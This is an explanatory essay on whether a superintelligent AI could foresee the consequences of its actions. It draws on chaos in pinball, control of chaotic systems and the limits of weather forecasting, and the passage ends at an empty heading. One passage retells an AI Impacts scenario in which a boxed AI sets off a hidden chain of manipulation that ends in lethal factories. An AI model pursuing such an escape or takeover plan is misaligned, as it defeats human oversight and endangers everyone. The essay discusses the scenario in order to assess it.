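# Can a self-improving AI predict all the consequences of its actions, and does planning require simulating the future?

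## What it means to predict the consequences of an action

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. A person driving to the airport is an agent, and so is a chess program. Actions usually have more consequences than the one the agent wanted. The driver reaches the airport, but she also burns fuel and holds up the cars behind her. An agent that foresaw more of these consequences might choose better and do less damage. A self-improving AI changes its own program or builds its successor, so later versions may be more capable than the one that made the change. If such an AI became far more capable than people, could it foresee all the consequences of its actions?

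### Three questions

Discussions of this subject often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether an agent can predict everything its action will cause, whether it must do so to plan well, and whether it must do so to act safely.

An agent may plan well without being able to predict every consequence of its actions, just as a driver can get to the airport without knowing what colour the next traffic light will be. The agent may have no use for full prediction even if it is possible. Working out where each raindrop will land on the windscreen, for example, would not change any of the driver's turns.

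A plan can achieve its goal and still be unsafe. A route planner that minimises travel time can leave schoolchildren out of its calculations, because they hardly affect travel time, and may then send traffic past a school just as lessons end. A driver who slows to walking pace outside the school does not need to predict which child will step into the road. Even perfect foresight would not make an agent safe, because an agent can foresee a harm and not try to prevent it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related point that two minds that are very good at predicting will probably make similar predictions, while two that are very good at steering will often steer towards different outcomes.

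### A drive across a city

Suppose the driver lives across the city from the airport. Every route passes through one junction, where she chooses between a bridge and the ring road. The whole trip takes 20 minutes by the bridge when traffic is clear and 50 when the bridge is jammed, which happens on three days in ten. It always takes 32 minutes by the ring road. She can see the bridge from the junction but not from home.

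If she must choose a route before leaving, the bridge is better, with an average of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 minutes. If she waits until the junction and takes the ring road only when she sees a jam, the average falls to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 32 = 23.6 minutes, and she doesn't need to predict whether there will be a jam.

A **policy** is a rule that gives an agent's action for each situation, such as "take the bridge if it is clear, otherwise the ring road." In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Recourse*, Polychronopoulos and Tsitsiklis (1993) studied vehicles that learn about congestion only as they reach each intersection, and argued that the goal in such cases should be to find the best policy rather than the best path. Hall had reached a similar conclusion in *The Fastest Path through a Network with Random Time-Dependent Travel Times* (1986), for travel times that also vary with the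 hour. A good policy can send a vehicle up a road mainly to find out whether it is clear, and back again if it is not. Finding the best policy can take a lot of computation. Polychronopoulos and Tsitsiklis's method for the general case solves a separate routing problem for every set of traffic patterns that might still be possible. Ten patterns produce 1,023 problems and thirty produce more than a billion, although many of these sets may never come up in practice.

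A **world model** is whatever an agent uses to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. This definition comes, nearly word for word, from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*. The driver's world model consists of three travel times and the frequency of jams. **Planning** means choosing actions by comparing their predicted results, as she did with the averages above. A **horizon** is how far ahead a prediction or plan reaches, and hers ends at the airport.

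Her model also uses **coarse-graining**, which means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale quantities and leaving out the fine detail. The word "jammed" stands in for hundreds of cars, each with a position and a speed. How much detail an agent can leave out depends on what it wants to know. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a drawer. A model for predicting whether the drawer opens can omit the texture of the wood, but it must include the possibility of a latch.

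A **simulation** is a prediction made by computing a system's states one after another, which is close to the narrow definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). A traffic simulation would move every car in the city forward one second at a time until the driver arrived. Many predictions don't require simulation. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a coin that starts on heads and turns over once a minute. Because a hundred is even, we can predict that the coin will show heads after a hundred minutes without computing the ninety-nine positions in between.

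Researchers disagree on whether a world model has to be a simulator. According to *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a world model simulates possible futures, and an agent plans by generating several of them and comparing them. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires only that the model predict how task-relevant parts of the environment may change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces both usages, one centred on understanding the world's structure and the other on simulating the world forward in time, and gives priority to understanding. The broader definition, which requires only prediction, is more useful here because under the narrower one, all planning with a world model would count as simulation by definition.

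Even a planner that simulates the future may simulate only one step at a time. Sutton and Barto's chapter describes an agent that learns to navigate a maze of 47 positions. After each real move, the agent picks positions it has already visited, uses its model to predict the result of one step from each, and updates its estimate of how good that step is. The agent needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal path without this planning, about five runs with five simulated steps per real move, and about three with fifty. It could find the path without computing a whole route in advance because each estimate drew on the estimates for neighbouring positions.

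In another maze from the same chapter, the experimenters opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, and two of the three agents never used it. Their models contained no shortcut, so the more they planned, the less likely they were to find it by chance. The third agent found it because its design encouraged it to retry moves it had not made for a long time.

### Four strengths of prediction

"Predicting the consequences" can mean several things, and the drive to the airport illustrates four of them.

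The most demanding kind of prediction covers the exact course of events. For a car trip, a forecaster might predict that the driver will cross the bridge in the left lane, wait 41 seconds at the third light and park at 14:32. To get this right, the forecaster would need to track every car and pedestrian that could affect the driver.

A probability distribution over outcomes assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Under the driver's policy, the trip takes 20 minutes with probability 0.7 and 32 minutes with probability 0.3. According to *Path comparisons for a priori and time-adaptive decisions in stochastic, time-varying networks* (2003), travellers on congested road networks can at best know their travel times in advance as probabilities. A model can represent these probabilities in two ways. For the sum of a dozen dice, a distribution model lists every possible sum with its probability,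 while a sample model produces the result of a single roll. Sutton and Barto note in their chapter that sample models are often much easier to obtain.

A bound on the chance of a bad outcome is a weaker prediction still. Suppose check-in closes 40 minutes after the driver leaves home. If she commits to the bridge, she has a 30 per cent chance of missing her flight. If she decides at the junction, she is never late in the model. But the model leaves out breakdowns and closed roads, so a careful driver would claim only that her chance of being late is below, say, one in a hundred. She can defend that claim by showing that the bad cases together are rare enough, without working out how likely each arrival time is.

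The last kind is an abstract claim, such as "it will arrive", that does not specify a route. In Yudkowsky's essay, a friend drives a passenger to the airport through a city the passenger does not know. The passenger cannot predict any individual turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive. He does not need to know where they started, only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets. A reader of the essay replied that this was not strange and compared it to a thermostat. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C, anyone can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in.

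An exact forecast implies a distribution, and a distribution implies a bound. The abstract claim would also follow from an exact forecast, but the passenger infers it from what he knows about the driver's aims and abilities. This makes the claim easy to reach, but it covers only what the driver is trying to bring about. The passenger can't predict from it whether she will run a red light on the way, and consequences outside the goal are often the ones that matter for safety.

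### From Laplace to self-improving machines

The ideal of complete foresight is older than computers. In his *Essay on probabilities* of 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all this information. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Laplace's model of successful prediction was astronomy, where Halley had predicted that a comet would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Laplace thought that the path of a single molecule of air was just as regular as an orbit, and that any difference between them came from human ignorance.

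He thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence. The passage comes near the start of a book about probability, which he recommended as a tool for people who know only part of the truth.

A century and a half later, the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to think that a machine might far surpass people. In a 1965 paragraph quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether it would happen remains disputed, and Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem, since each gain in ability might make the next one easier or might yield less and less. He does not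 expect anyone to calculate the course of such a process precisely, but hopes for a more abstract forecast of whether the growth would feed on itself at all.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, challenge the idea that Good's machine in Laplace's predictable world would foresee nearly everything. They argue that even a machine with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics, could not do some tasks well. Their main reason is chaos, the growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state into large differences later. Predictions contain errors because instruments have finite precision, theories hold only where someone has tested them, and outside forces intrude. Some of these errors can be reduced, but quantum physics leaves some error that no intelligence can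 remove, and in a chaotic system that error eventually grows large enough to matter.

Heninger and Johnson accept that one can still predict the statistics of the motion in simpler chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In harder cases, the statistics also shift unpredictably, and coarse-graining can fail. For example, someone modelling a brain neuron by neuron might have to model its proteins, or something smaller still.

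*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that intelligence becomes much less useful without better predictions to plan on. Several readers on the forum LessWrong objected to this claim. One said that people cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. Another suggested that a capable adviser would propose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. A third separated two claims in the essay, since a machine could fall well short of omniscience and still be far more capable than any human being. But another commenter insisted that no agent can control more than it can predict. The example of the driver at the junction gives some support to both sides. She does not need to forecast the jam, but her policy works only because she can predict how long each road will take once she has seen the bridge.

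Laplace's intelligence had four advantages that no real agent has, and losing any of them makes full prediction harder. First, it knew the exact state of the world. Real measurements contain errors, which limit predictions of both a pinball table and the weather, and weather forecasts also raise the question of how much detail to include. Second, it had unlimited computing power. Predicting a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule, can take a lot of computation even when the rule and the starting state are known perfectly. Third, nothing reacted to its forecasts. A machine built to do the opposite of whatever is predicted creates a logical problem for the predictor. Fourth, it viewed the universe as if from outside, while a program that rewrites itself is part of the world it has to predict, and so is the successor it is about to create.

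The other cases concern how much prediction an agent needs. The case of MuZero, a program that plays board games and video games, is about what a planner can leave out, and a mathematical theorem is about what an agent's choices reveal about its world model. The obstacle to predicting people is partly moral, because a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person. The case on certifying plans is about safety, specifically what an agent would have to establish about a plan before carrying it out.

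## A pinball among three disks: how small errors grow

Laplace's intelligence knew the exact position of everything in the universe. Pinball shows how much harder prediction becomes when an agent's knowledge of even one ball's position is slightly off. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a post for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculated how quickly a tiny error in the ball's position grows. He used a simplified game that is also the opening example in ChaosBook, a graduate textbook on chaos.

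Three disks stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless table. A ball travels in a straight line at constant speed until it hits a disk, then bounces off like light off a mirror. A player launches the ball once and tries to make it bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

### Twelve bounces

Suppose the ball approaches a disk of radius R along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. It hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ, and bounces off at an angle of 2θ to its incoming path.

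Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db₀ to one side. It strikes the disk at a slightly different angle, θ + dθ, where db₀ = R cos θ dθ. The two balls arrived in parallel, but they leave with an angle of 2dθ between their paths. They must then cross a gap of at least L to reach the next disk, and by that time they are at least 2L dθ apart. Combining these steps gives the new distance between them:

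db₁ ≥ 2L dθ = 2L db₀ / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db₀

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. It equals 1 only in a head-on collision, so glancing collisions separate the balls faster. At θ = 60°, for example, the distance grows twice as much as in a head-on collision.

The same thing happens at every bounce, so after N bounces the distance is at least (2L/R)ᴺ times its starting value. Heninger used disks with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, so 2L/R is 5. If the player's aim is off by the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, the error after eight bounces is 0.04 mm. Four bounces later it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that the player expected to hit the middle of the next disk may miss it.

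Making the launcher more accurate helps only a little. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre controls the ball for about three bounces, and one a million times more accurate, with errors no larger than an atom, controls it for about twelve. Each thousandfold gain in precision adds only about four bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by 625 and five multiply it by 3,125.

### Chaos and the Lyapunov time

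The pinball game is chaotic, and the **Lyapunov exponent** measures how fast its errors grow. If δ is the error at the start, the error after a time t is roughly δ × e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. On Heninger's table, λ is at least 1.6 per bounce, the natural logarithm of 5. ChaosBook defines the **Lyapunov time** as the time an error takes to grow from δ to the size of the whole system, D:

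T ≈ (1/λ) ln(D/δ)

If D is the 2 cm radius of a disk and δ is the width of an atom, T is about 12 bounces. (Other writers use the same name for 1/λ alone, the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7.) T depends on the logarithm of the starting error, which is why a huge gain in precision adds so little time.

To count as chaotic in ChaosBook, a system needs mixing as well as growing errors. Mixing means that paths keep folding back into the same region and coming close together again. With only two disks, two neighbouring balls would separate, but they would fly off and never come near each other again. With three disks, a ball that stays in play has two possible targets after every bounce, so it could visit the disks in 4,096 different sequences over the next twelve bounces.

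Chaos does not always matter in practice. The solar system is chaotic too, but astronomers have no trouble tracking the planets from year to year. As a rule of thumb, ChaosBook treats chaos as a concern when the Lyapunov time is much shorter than the period of interest.

More computing power would not extend the pinball forecast, because the forecaster doesn't know the ball's starting point precisely enough. Heninger points out that anyone who knew it exactly could trace the ball's path with a straightedge and compass. The forecast loses about 0.7 of a decimal digit of precision with each bounce, so predicting a hundred bounces would require the starting position to about seventy digits. An ordinary computer can handle numbers that long, but no instrument can measure a position that precisely.

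A century before Laplace, the German philosopher Leibniz used colliding spheres to illustrate much the same ideal of foresight, but it fails in that kind of system. ChaosBook explains that a forecaster can only follow a small cluster of possible starting points, and in a chaotic system the cluster soon spreads out.

Quantum mechanics sets the final limit on precision. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exact its velocity becomes. Heninger takes the width of an atom as the best precision this allows, but the limit is much smaller for something as heavy as a ball. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated it for billiard balls weighing 160 grams and moving at one metre per second. The smallest possible error was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, some two million times smaller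 than an atom. On Heninger's table, an error of that size would take about 21 bounces to grow larger than a disk. The figure of twelve bounces therefore depends on how precisely people can machine and aim a real ball, since the quantum limit comes somewhat later.

Billiard balls become unpredictable sooner. In Albrecht and Phillips's model, they travel about a metre between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by about 70, and quantum uncertainty makes their motion unpredictable after eight collisions. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) starts with an error of only 10⁻³⁵ m, the Planck length, at which physicists expect current theories to break down. Even with this tiny error, a billiard ball's direction becomes completely uncertain after 16 collisions.

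A full quantum calculation gives a probability for each place where the ball might turn up, but it does not predict where someone will actually find it. In quantum mechanics, a wave describes where the ball might be. Heninger explains that the centre of the wave at first follows the path that ordinary mechanics predicts, while its width grows at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. After twelve bounces the wave is several centimetres wide, and a bounce or two later it covers the whole table. *What Do Bouncing Balls Tell Us About the Universe?* (2025) describes the same spreading for an electron in a stadium-shaped cavity.

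Probabilities can still be very informative even though nobody can predict where one particular ball will be after thirty bounces. In ChaosBook's version of the game, almost every ball eventually escapes from between the disks, and a physicist can calculate very precisely how quickly a large number of balls will leave. For disks of radius 1 whose centres are 6 apart, and balls moving at speed 1, the share still in play falls in the long run by about a third per unit of time. The textbook gives this rate to thirty decimal places.

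### Does unpredictability limit skill?

Heninger concludes from his calculation that chaos limits the skill of any player. With better cameras and a more precise table, a superintelligence might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than people can, but it would soon reach the same limit on prediction. He argues that if you cannot predict what will happen, you "cannot plan a strategy that allows you ..."

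AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to apply the idea to the gap between people and the best possible intelligence. Most people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly as children. In chess, computers have been better than the best human players since 1997, so people were clearly playing well below the best possible level. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan for a ball that bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. An AI could beat human players only by reacting faster or by steering the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

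Good human players already do the latter. Heninger notes that some people are much better at pinball than others. He says professionals catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers. This keeps the ball mostly out of the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Heninger finds this rather boring to watch, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

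On LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called Heninger's conclusion a non sequitur, because the calculation is about a ball that nobody touches after the launch, while skill at pinball depends on controlling the ball. Gwern asked whether Heninger would have reached a different conclusion if the limit had been 120 bounces, or 1,200. If not, the calculation had nothing to do with the conclusion. He also complained that Heninger had hidden the professionals' strategy in a footnote, but another reader pointed out that the strategy appears in the post's conclusion.

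Several other readers accepted the mathematics but not the inference. One repeated Gwern's claim that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired. Another thought the post should have been called "You can't predict everything about a game of pinball", since what counts as a good prediction depends on what the player is trying to do. But one reader defended Heninger's broader point, arguing that limited precision in measurement and movement also limits how useful intelligence can be.

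Heninger is right that, in the game he analysed, a player with a single launch and no flippers cannot keep the ball between the disks for long, however clever the player is. The best shot is along the line joining the centres of two disks, where a perfectly aimed ball would bounce back and forth forever. Any error grows with each bounce, so even a launcher accurate to the width of an atom would lose the ball within about a dozen bounces.

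But his conclusion about strategy does not apply to a real pinball machine. A professional still has to predict the ball's path from the flipper to the ramp, but that path is short and not chaotic. When she catches the ball again, the error in her last shot no longer matters, so she can play well for hours without making a long forecast. Chaos limits her only if she has to send the ball through a chaotic region and cannot touch it on the way.

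Heninger and Gwern agree that good pinball players avoid the chaos. Heninger treats this as a sign that chaos limits skill, while Gwern says that control usually means avoiding trouble. How much the limit matters depends on whether an agent can reach its goal another way. A pinball player can, because the machine has ramps that score well.

A player who ignored the rules would have even more ways to get a high score. Gwern suggested moving the ball with a magnet, opening the back of the machine to change the settings, or faking a photograph of the score.

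### Steering a chaotic system

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that very small adjustments can steer a system even while it is behaving chaotically. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly, such as the back-and-forth path between two pinball disks. These orbits are unstable, so the system does not stay on any of them for long, but in the systems Ott and colleagues studied, it keeps coming back near them.

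Their method begins by recording the system's behaviour, identifying some of the shorter orbits and choosing the most useful one. The controller waits until the system comes close to that orbit, then slightly changes one setting, such as a voltage. It makes another small correction each time the system completes the orbit.

In the simplest case, let x be the system's distance from the chosen orbit in the direction in which errors grow, and let λ now be the factor by which that distance grows on each pass. Changing the setting by an amount p shifts the orbit by gp, where the experimenter measures g beforehand. On the next pass, the system's distance from the original orbit is

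x′ = gp + λ(x − gp)

To make x′ zero, the controller sets gp = λx/(λ − 1). If λ is 5 and the system is 1 mm to the right of the orbit, the controller shifts the orbit 1.25 mm to the right. The system is now 0.25 mm to the left of the shifted orbit. The instability multiplies this distance by five, to 1.25 mm, which moves the system onto the original orbit.

Experimenters can use the method without knowing the system's equations, because they can estimate λ, g and the orbit itself from measurements. Later in 1990, another group used it to control a chaotic system in the laboratory and switched between two orbits at will. Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be an advantage. Small adjustments can move a chaotic system onto many different orbits, but they only slightly change the motion of a system that settles into one regular cycle.

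In pinball, feedback can replace a long forecast. Suppose errors grow exactly fivefold at each bounce and a camera can locate the ball to within 0.01 mm. If a player launches the ball with that accuracy and then leaves it alone, it goes out of play after about five bounces. If a machine instead nudges the ball back on course at every bounce, each nudge leaves an error of up to 0.01 mm, which grows to 0.05 mm before the next one. The machine can keep the ball in play indefinitely with nudges of less than a tenth of a millimetre, and it never has to predict more than one bounce ahead.

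If the machine can act only at every fifth bounce, the error grows to about 3 cm between corrections and the ball gets away. A camera a thousand times more accurate would let the machine wait about four bounces longer. Gwern made the same point more generally: fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. His example was the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which would disperse within milliseconds if nothing held it in place. Fairly simple control systems can hold it because they react very quickly.

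An agent can also keep a system within safe limits without choosing its path. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) reviews a method for doing this in systems that, like the pinball, behave chaotically for a while and then escape. The designer finds a "safe set" of states inside the region where the system should stay. *Partially controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz equations* (2016) explains how. The designer starts with the whole region and removes every state from which the system would need too large a correction to come back. This shrinks the region, so some of the remaining states may now need a larger correction. The designer repeats the process until there are no more states to remove.

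Whenever a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set, a small correction puts it back. *Beyond partial control* (2021) reports that these corrections can be smaller than the disturbances. Because the disturbances are stronger, the controller cannot determine the system's path, which remains chaotic. It can still guarantee that the system will not escape, as long as the disturbances stay within the limits the designer assumed. This guarantee is a bound on bad outcomes, like the driver's claim about catching her flight.

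### Where feedback fails

Feedback requires an agent to observe the system, respond before the error grows too large, and be able to push the system back. Ott and colleagues' controller fails if any of these is missing. It needs a fresh measurement on every pass, and it can act only when the system is already close to the chosen orbit. If it can make only very small adjustments, it may have to wait a long time for the system to come close enough. An occasional strong disturbance can knock the system off the orbit, and the controller then has to wait again. If these disturbances come too often, the method stops working.

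The safe-set method has similar limits. The 2016 work assumes that each correction takes much less time than it takes the system to change noticeably. A starting state outside the safe set may need a larger correction than the controller can make, although *Beyond partial control* describes a way to bring such states gradually closer to the set.

Some actions cannot be corrected afterward. A pinball player can do nothing once the ball has rolled between the flippers, and a company that releases a chemical into a river cannot retrieve it. Before taking such an action, an agent has to rely on a forecast, or on a bound that holds however events turn out. It may be able to test a small, reversible version first, but the test may not reveal what happens at full scale.

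*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* discusses a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everyone. According to AI Impacts, no intelligence could make the predictions that such a plan requires, because at some point the chain would run into something chaotic. This objection is strong if the AI acts once and then waits, but much weaker if it can watch events unfold and keep intervening, because it would then need to predict only as far as its next chance to act.

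### An argument that proves too much

Another LessWrong contributor objected that arguments from chaos prove too much. In simplified form, the argument is that planning requires prediction and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, so no agent can plan well enough to become superintelligent. Nothing in this reasoning is specific to machines, so it would also imply that people cannot plan, yet people plan all the time.

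The argument can avoid this result only by adding the premise that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world and only chaos is left. The contributor thought this would be very hard to establish, since anyone defending it would have to allow for the discoveries people still expect to make and rule out every way of avoiding or altering chaotic systems.

The objection works against anyone who claims that chaos makes superintelligence impossible, but neither Heninger nor AI Impacts claims this. Heninger argues only that chaos puts a low limit on some skills, for people as well as AI. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that detailed prediction, and with it high intelligence, matters less for long-term goals, so people aided by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligent AI. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because intelligence still gives some advantage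 in chaotic settings and many of the things people do badly do not seem to be inherently unpredictable.

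## The weather forecast: when less detail predicts better

On the pinball table, each thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same few bounces, so without the quantum limit, a player could predict as far ahead as she liked by improving her measurements. The weather may be harder to predict. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that each improvement in measuring the atmosphere extends the forecast by less than the one before, and that even unlimited improvement would add only a finite amount of time.

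### Why finer measurement adds less and less time

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the argument using a computer weather model. Such a model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km across in the best global models, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose the model can forecast large storms seven days ahead with perfect observations. Its remaining errors come from the detail inside the boxes, so the forecasters halve the width of the boxes. The detail they still miss is now smaller, but errors in small whirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones. If errors grow twice as fast at half the size, the finer grid adds only 3.5 days to the forecast, and halving the width again adds 1.75 days.

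After n halvings, the forecast reaches

T = 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = 7 × (2 − 1/2ⁿ) days

which is always less than 14. Ten halvings would shrink the boxes to about 10 metres and bring the forecast within ten minutes of the limit. The factor of one half is only Palmer's illustration. If each halving added a fraction r of what the previous one added, the limit would be 7/(1 − r) days, which is finite for any r below 1.

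Each halving of the boxes also requires more computing. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that a model with half the horizontal resolution might run ten times faster. By that estimate, the first halving would extend the forecast by three and a half days and require ten times as much computing. The fifth would add about five hours, and the model would then need a hundred thousand times as much computing as the original.

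According to Lorenz, errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. They are small, but after a day or so they cause errors in the larger weather patterns of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. These larger errors then double every three days, as they would if they had been there from the start. If nothing slowed the doubling, the wind error would reach 16 metres per second after another twelve days, which is the difference between a calm day and a near gale. In Lorenz's 1969 model, individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, the highs and lows on a weather map for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

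In a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People now use "the butterfly effect" for any system that is sensitive to its starting state, including a simple set of three equations Lorenz published in 1963. But in that system, as in pinball, you can forecast as far ahead as you want if the starting error is small enough. Palmer, Döring and Seregin argue in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that Lorenz meant something stronger, a time limit on forecasts that you can't extend by reducing the starting error unless you eliminate it entirely. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have such a limit.

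### Where the two-week figure comes from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the estimate that weather is predictable for about two weeks to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, though meteorologists often credit Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, and extrapolating from this result suggested a limit of about two weeks.

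Lorenz's 1969 model is a poor tool for calculating the limit. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, meteorologists widely accept his theory but not the model behind it, mainly because its equation describes two-dimensional flow and fits badly with the energy distribution he emphasised. Vonich and Hakim add that the model leaves out friction-like energy losses and the process by which temperature contrasts feed storms, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged.

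More realistic models give somewhat longer limits. Vonich and Hakim cite one estimate that forecasts for the middle latitudes would reach about 15 days if starting errors were a tenth of their present size. In other experiments, researchers ran the same model twice from almost identical states, and the two runs stopped drifting apart after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of the random errors, can extend skill to about 23 days.

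Today's forecasts have not yet reached Lorenz's limit. Durran and Gingrich (2014) concluded that errors in the large patterns may often limit forecasts, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, report that the upward spread would become the main problem only if starting errors fell to 10 to 20 per cent of their current level. Until then, better measurements of the large patterns should bring useful improvements in forecasts.

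### Hindcasts that reach a month

Vonich and Hakim wanted to know how far ahead they could forecast the weather if they began from the best possible starting state. They used GraphCast, a neural network trained on several decades of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the two most recent states. Feeding each prediction back in produces a longer forecast.

They took their starting states from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For each one they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that actually followed, and calculated how each number in the starting state should change to make the forecast more accurate:

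x_new = x_old − η × ∂L/∂x

Here x is the starting state, L is the forecast's total error and η sets the size of the change. They repeated this step up to a hundred times for the first two days of the forecast, then lengthened the period by three days and began again from the improved state.

The method worked for all 732 starting times they tried, two for each day of 2020. Ten days into the forecast, the adjustment reduced the error by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the fitting to 32 days. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal in a large-scale pressure pattern. The forecasts met the usual standard for usefulness, a correlation of 0.6, for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

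These were hindcasts, since the method chose the starting state using the weather of the following weeks, which a forecaster would not yet have. Similarly, someone who has watched a pinball bounce thirty times could search for a launch position that reproduces its path, but would be no better at predicting the next ball.

Very little of the fitted adjustments carries over to other days. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent. For temperature and wind, the resemblance between successive adjustments faded within a day or two. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting states in time to make a real forecast.

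Fitting can also hide faults in the model. If a clock loses ten minutes a day, its owner can make it show the right time on Friday by setting it forty minutes fast on Monday. To find out how much of the improvement came from hiding faults in GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Adjustments that only corrected mistakes in ERA5 should have helped both models about equally. After four days, the adjustments had reduced the error by 62 per cent in GraphCast and by 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather.

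Part of the difference may come from transferring the starting states, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two and has no input for vertical air motion. In Vonich and Hakim's earlier study of a 2021 heatwave, the two models' ten-day forecasts improved by similar amounts. They conclude that the fitting corrected both errors in the data and faults in GraphCast.

They argue persuasively that GraphCast must have carried the weather forward fairly realistically. The starting state contains about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather it had to reproduce, too few for the fitting alone to have forced the match.

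### The missing butterfly effect

The month-long hindcasts came from a kind of model in which tiny errors do not grow as they do in physics-based models. In a 2023 study, Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based weather model. They ran groups of forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured how far the winds diverged over three days. When the starting differences were as large as today's measurement errors, the two models behaved similarly, though Pangu-Weather's forecasts diverged somewhat less.

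Selz and Craig then made the starting differences a thousand times smaller. In ICON, the differences grew extremely fast for the first few hours, then slowed as they reached larger scales. In Pangu-Weather, they grew at almost the same slow rate as the large ones had. After three days, the spread in Pangu-Weather was too small by a factor of about 100,000 in energy, or roughly 300 in wind speed. Anyone relying on the AI model would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely.

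This failure did not make Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. Three days ahead, its wind errors were slightly smaller than ICON's. It also used far less computing. Each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 core hours, while the most detailed ICON experiment, with boxes 2.5 km across, took 1.3 million.

In a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast and a hybrid that computes large air movements with ordinary physics. They looked for signs of a three-stage process that other researchers had described. Tiny errors first grow in storms and heavy rain, scrambling the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread outward through waves in the air, and finally grow until they affect the whole planet.

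Some of the AI models showed none of the signs. Others showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise in the computation and in some cases depended on the type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts and found slightly better results. Errors spread to larger scales in these models, but the models still captured the rapid early growth of very small errors poorly.

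Selz and Craig tested models that differed widely in size and design, so they suspected the training data. Palmer gives a reason why the data might not contain the effect. Weather observations are typically tens of kilometres apart, which is close enough to determine the large patterns but leaves the air almost completely uncertain at scales of about a kilometre. Errors at that scale are already nearly as large as they can be, so an AI model has no examples of tiny errors growing there.

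### Training on less detail

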